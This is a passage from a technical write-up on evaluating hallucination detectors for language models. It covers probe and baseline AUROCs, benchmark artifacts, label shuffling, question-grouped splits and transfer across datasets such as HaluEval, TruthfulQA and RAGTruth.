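| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
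| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. On that natural mixture, the probability of the answer would have a respectable AUROC of about 0.80, even though it is useless for detecting the associated errors, which are one in six of the total.

The errors hidden by the average may matter out of proportion to their number. Among the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 29% of Llama's errors were associated, compared with about 1% among the least popular, and people presumably ask about popular subjects more often.

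Part of the gap comes from the definition. It counts an error as associated when the model relies on the subject about as heavily as it does for correct answers, so a detector that measures this reliance has trouble telling these errors from correct answers. But the definition doesn't use answer probability or popularity, and both show the same gap. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately. That seems right, though sorting errors this way requires access to the model's internals.

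### Checks and their limits

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained only on the answers' text | Wording differs between the classes | Cues outside the answer, or too subtle for the classifier |
| A score based only on the question or task | The detector may just be finding hard questions | Cues in the answers |
| Shuffled labels, with all training repeated | Information about the test labels has leaked | Shortcuts in the data, since shuffling breaks their link with the labels |
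| Splits that keep each question's versions together | The detector remembers particular questions | Cues found throughout the dataset |
| Results by task and type of error | One group produces most of the AUROC | Shortcuts within a group |
| A dataset with a different origin | What the detector learned is specific to one dataset | Cues that both datasets share |

The text-only classifier should be trained on the same data as the detector and should never see the reference answer. Word counts are enough as input to start with, and they also capture length and the stock phrases of refusals. When the answers are pre-written, a high AUROC for this classifier is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed. If the model wrote the answers freely, its wrong answers may really be worded differently, and a detector can legitimately use that difference. In that case, it is more useful to test whether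 adding the detector score to the text classifier raises the AUROC on new questions.

Popularity in the table above is a question-only baseline, because it ignores the answer. It nearly matched the probes on Llama's unassociated errors, and on Mistral's it beat the probe that used the subject's activations. Much of the apparent success at detecting these errors could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects.

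When a dataset has one correct and one wrong answer to every question, both classes contain exactly the same questions, so any score based only on the question has an AUROC of 0.5. HaluEval pairs its answers this way, so detectors can't exploit question difficulty, but they can exploit differences in wording between correct and wrong answers. With freely generated answers, question difficulty is the greater risk. It's safest to run both baselines on either kind of dataset.

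### Shuffling and splitting

Shuffling only the test labels reveals almost nothing about whether a high AUROC comes from the benchmark itself. *PARALLAX* keeps each trained detector fixed, shuffles the test labels 30 times and reports the average AUROC, which is always close to 0.50 because random labels give an expected AUROC of 0.5 for any fixed scores. One detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval averaged 0.500 after shuffling, even though *PARALLAX* itself attributes the 1.00 to an artifact. The spread of the shuffled results can show whether an AUROC is distinguishable from chance, but 30 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.03.

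A more informative test is to shuffle all the labels before training and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the average AUROC is still clearly above 0.5, the procedure is leaking information about the test labels. This would happen if a researcher tried 80 layers and kept the one with the best test result.

Putting answers to the same question in both the training and test data can raise or lower a probe's AUROC. Suppose the data contain ten sampled answers to each question, and a model gets some questions wrong every time. A probe can then score well by remembering those questions. But if each question has one right and one wrong answer, split between training and test data, the test answer has the opposite label from the one the probe saw in training, so remembering the question may lower the AUROC.

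That may have happened with TruthfulQA. *PARALLAX* describes an 80/20 split that preserves the share of each label, but it doesn't mention keeping the pairs together. In such a random split, about 80% of the test answers have their opposite in the training data. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.66 for SAPLMA on the same model in *PARALLAX*. The studies also differ in other ways, including that *PARALLAX* compressed its models to 4 bits, so the split may explain only part of the gap.

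Cho and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of every answer, again grouped by question. The AUROC on unseen paraphrases was 0.926, which makes it unlikely that the probe depended on exact phrases. But a broader difference between how people state facts and how they state misconceptions could remain after paraphrasing.

### Moving to a new dataset

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69, so the activations contained some usable information. Detectors that need no training on labels also transferred poorly. ReDeEP, for example, has settings that must be tuned, and its AUROC on the Dolly dataset with Llama-3-8B was 0.62 when they were tuned on Dolly but 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

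Some of this failure may come from how the probes were tested. For most of them, the researchers used the layers that did best on RAGTruth as a whole, which rewards recognising the task. Several of the AUROCs also seem to be calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. In tests between RAGTruth's tasks, for example, one classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 wherever it flags every response. If all of a probe's scores rose above the threshold on a new dataset, it would get 0.5 this way even if it still ranked the answers well. SAPLMA's AUROCs don't show this pattern, and it still reached only 0.55 on SQuAD, so the poor transfer is probably real, though this is less certain for the other probes.

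Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On HaluEval their AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, so the worst of them ranked the answers backwards.

Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Mistral-7B's average rose from 0.39 to 0.81. A probe that fails on a new dataset may therefore have learned something real about correctness, but in a form too specific to its training data, so the failure alone doesn't prove that its original AUROC came from a shortcut.

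Successful transfer is just as ambiguous if the datasets are related. In *PARALLAX*, transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench scored 0.73, while all other pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.60. But HaluBench contains HaluEval's questions and answers. The datasets that Cho and colleagues combined all supply pre-written answers, which could also share cues.

Hallucination detectors other than probes can also generalise poorly. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets and 37 models, and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgements. Evaluation by GPT-4 did best overall.

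A better test for a probe meant for real use would be to train it on several datasets of the model's own free-form answers, then evaluate it on another whose questions and labels come from a different source.
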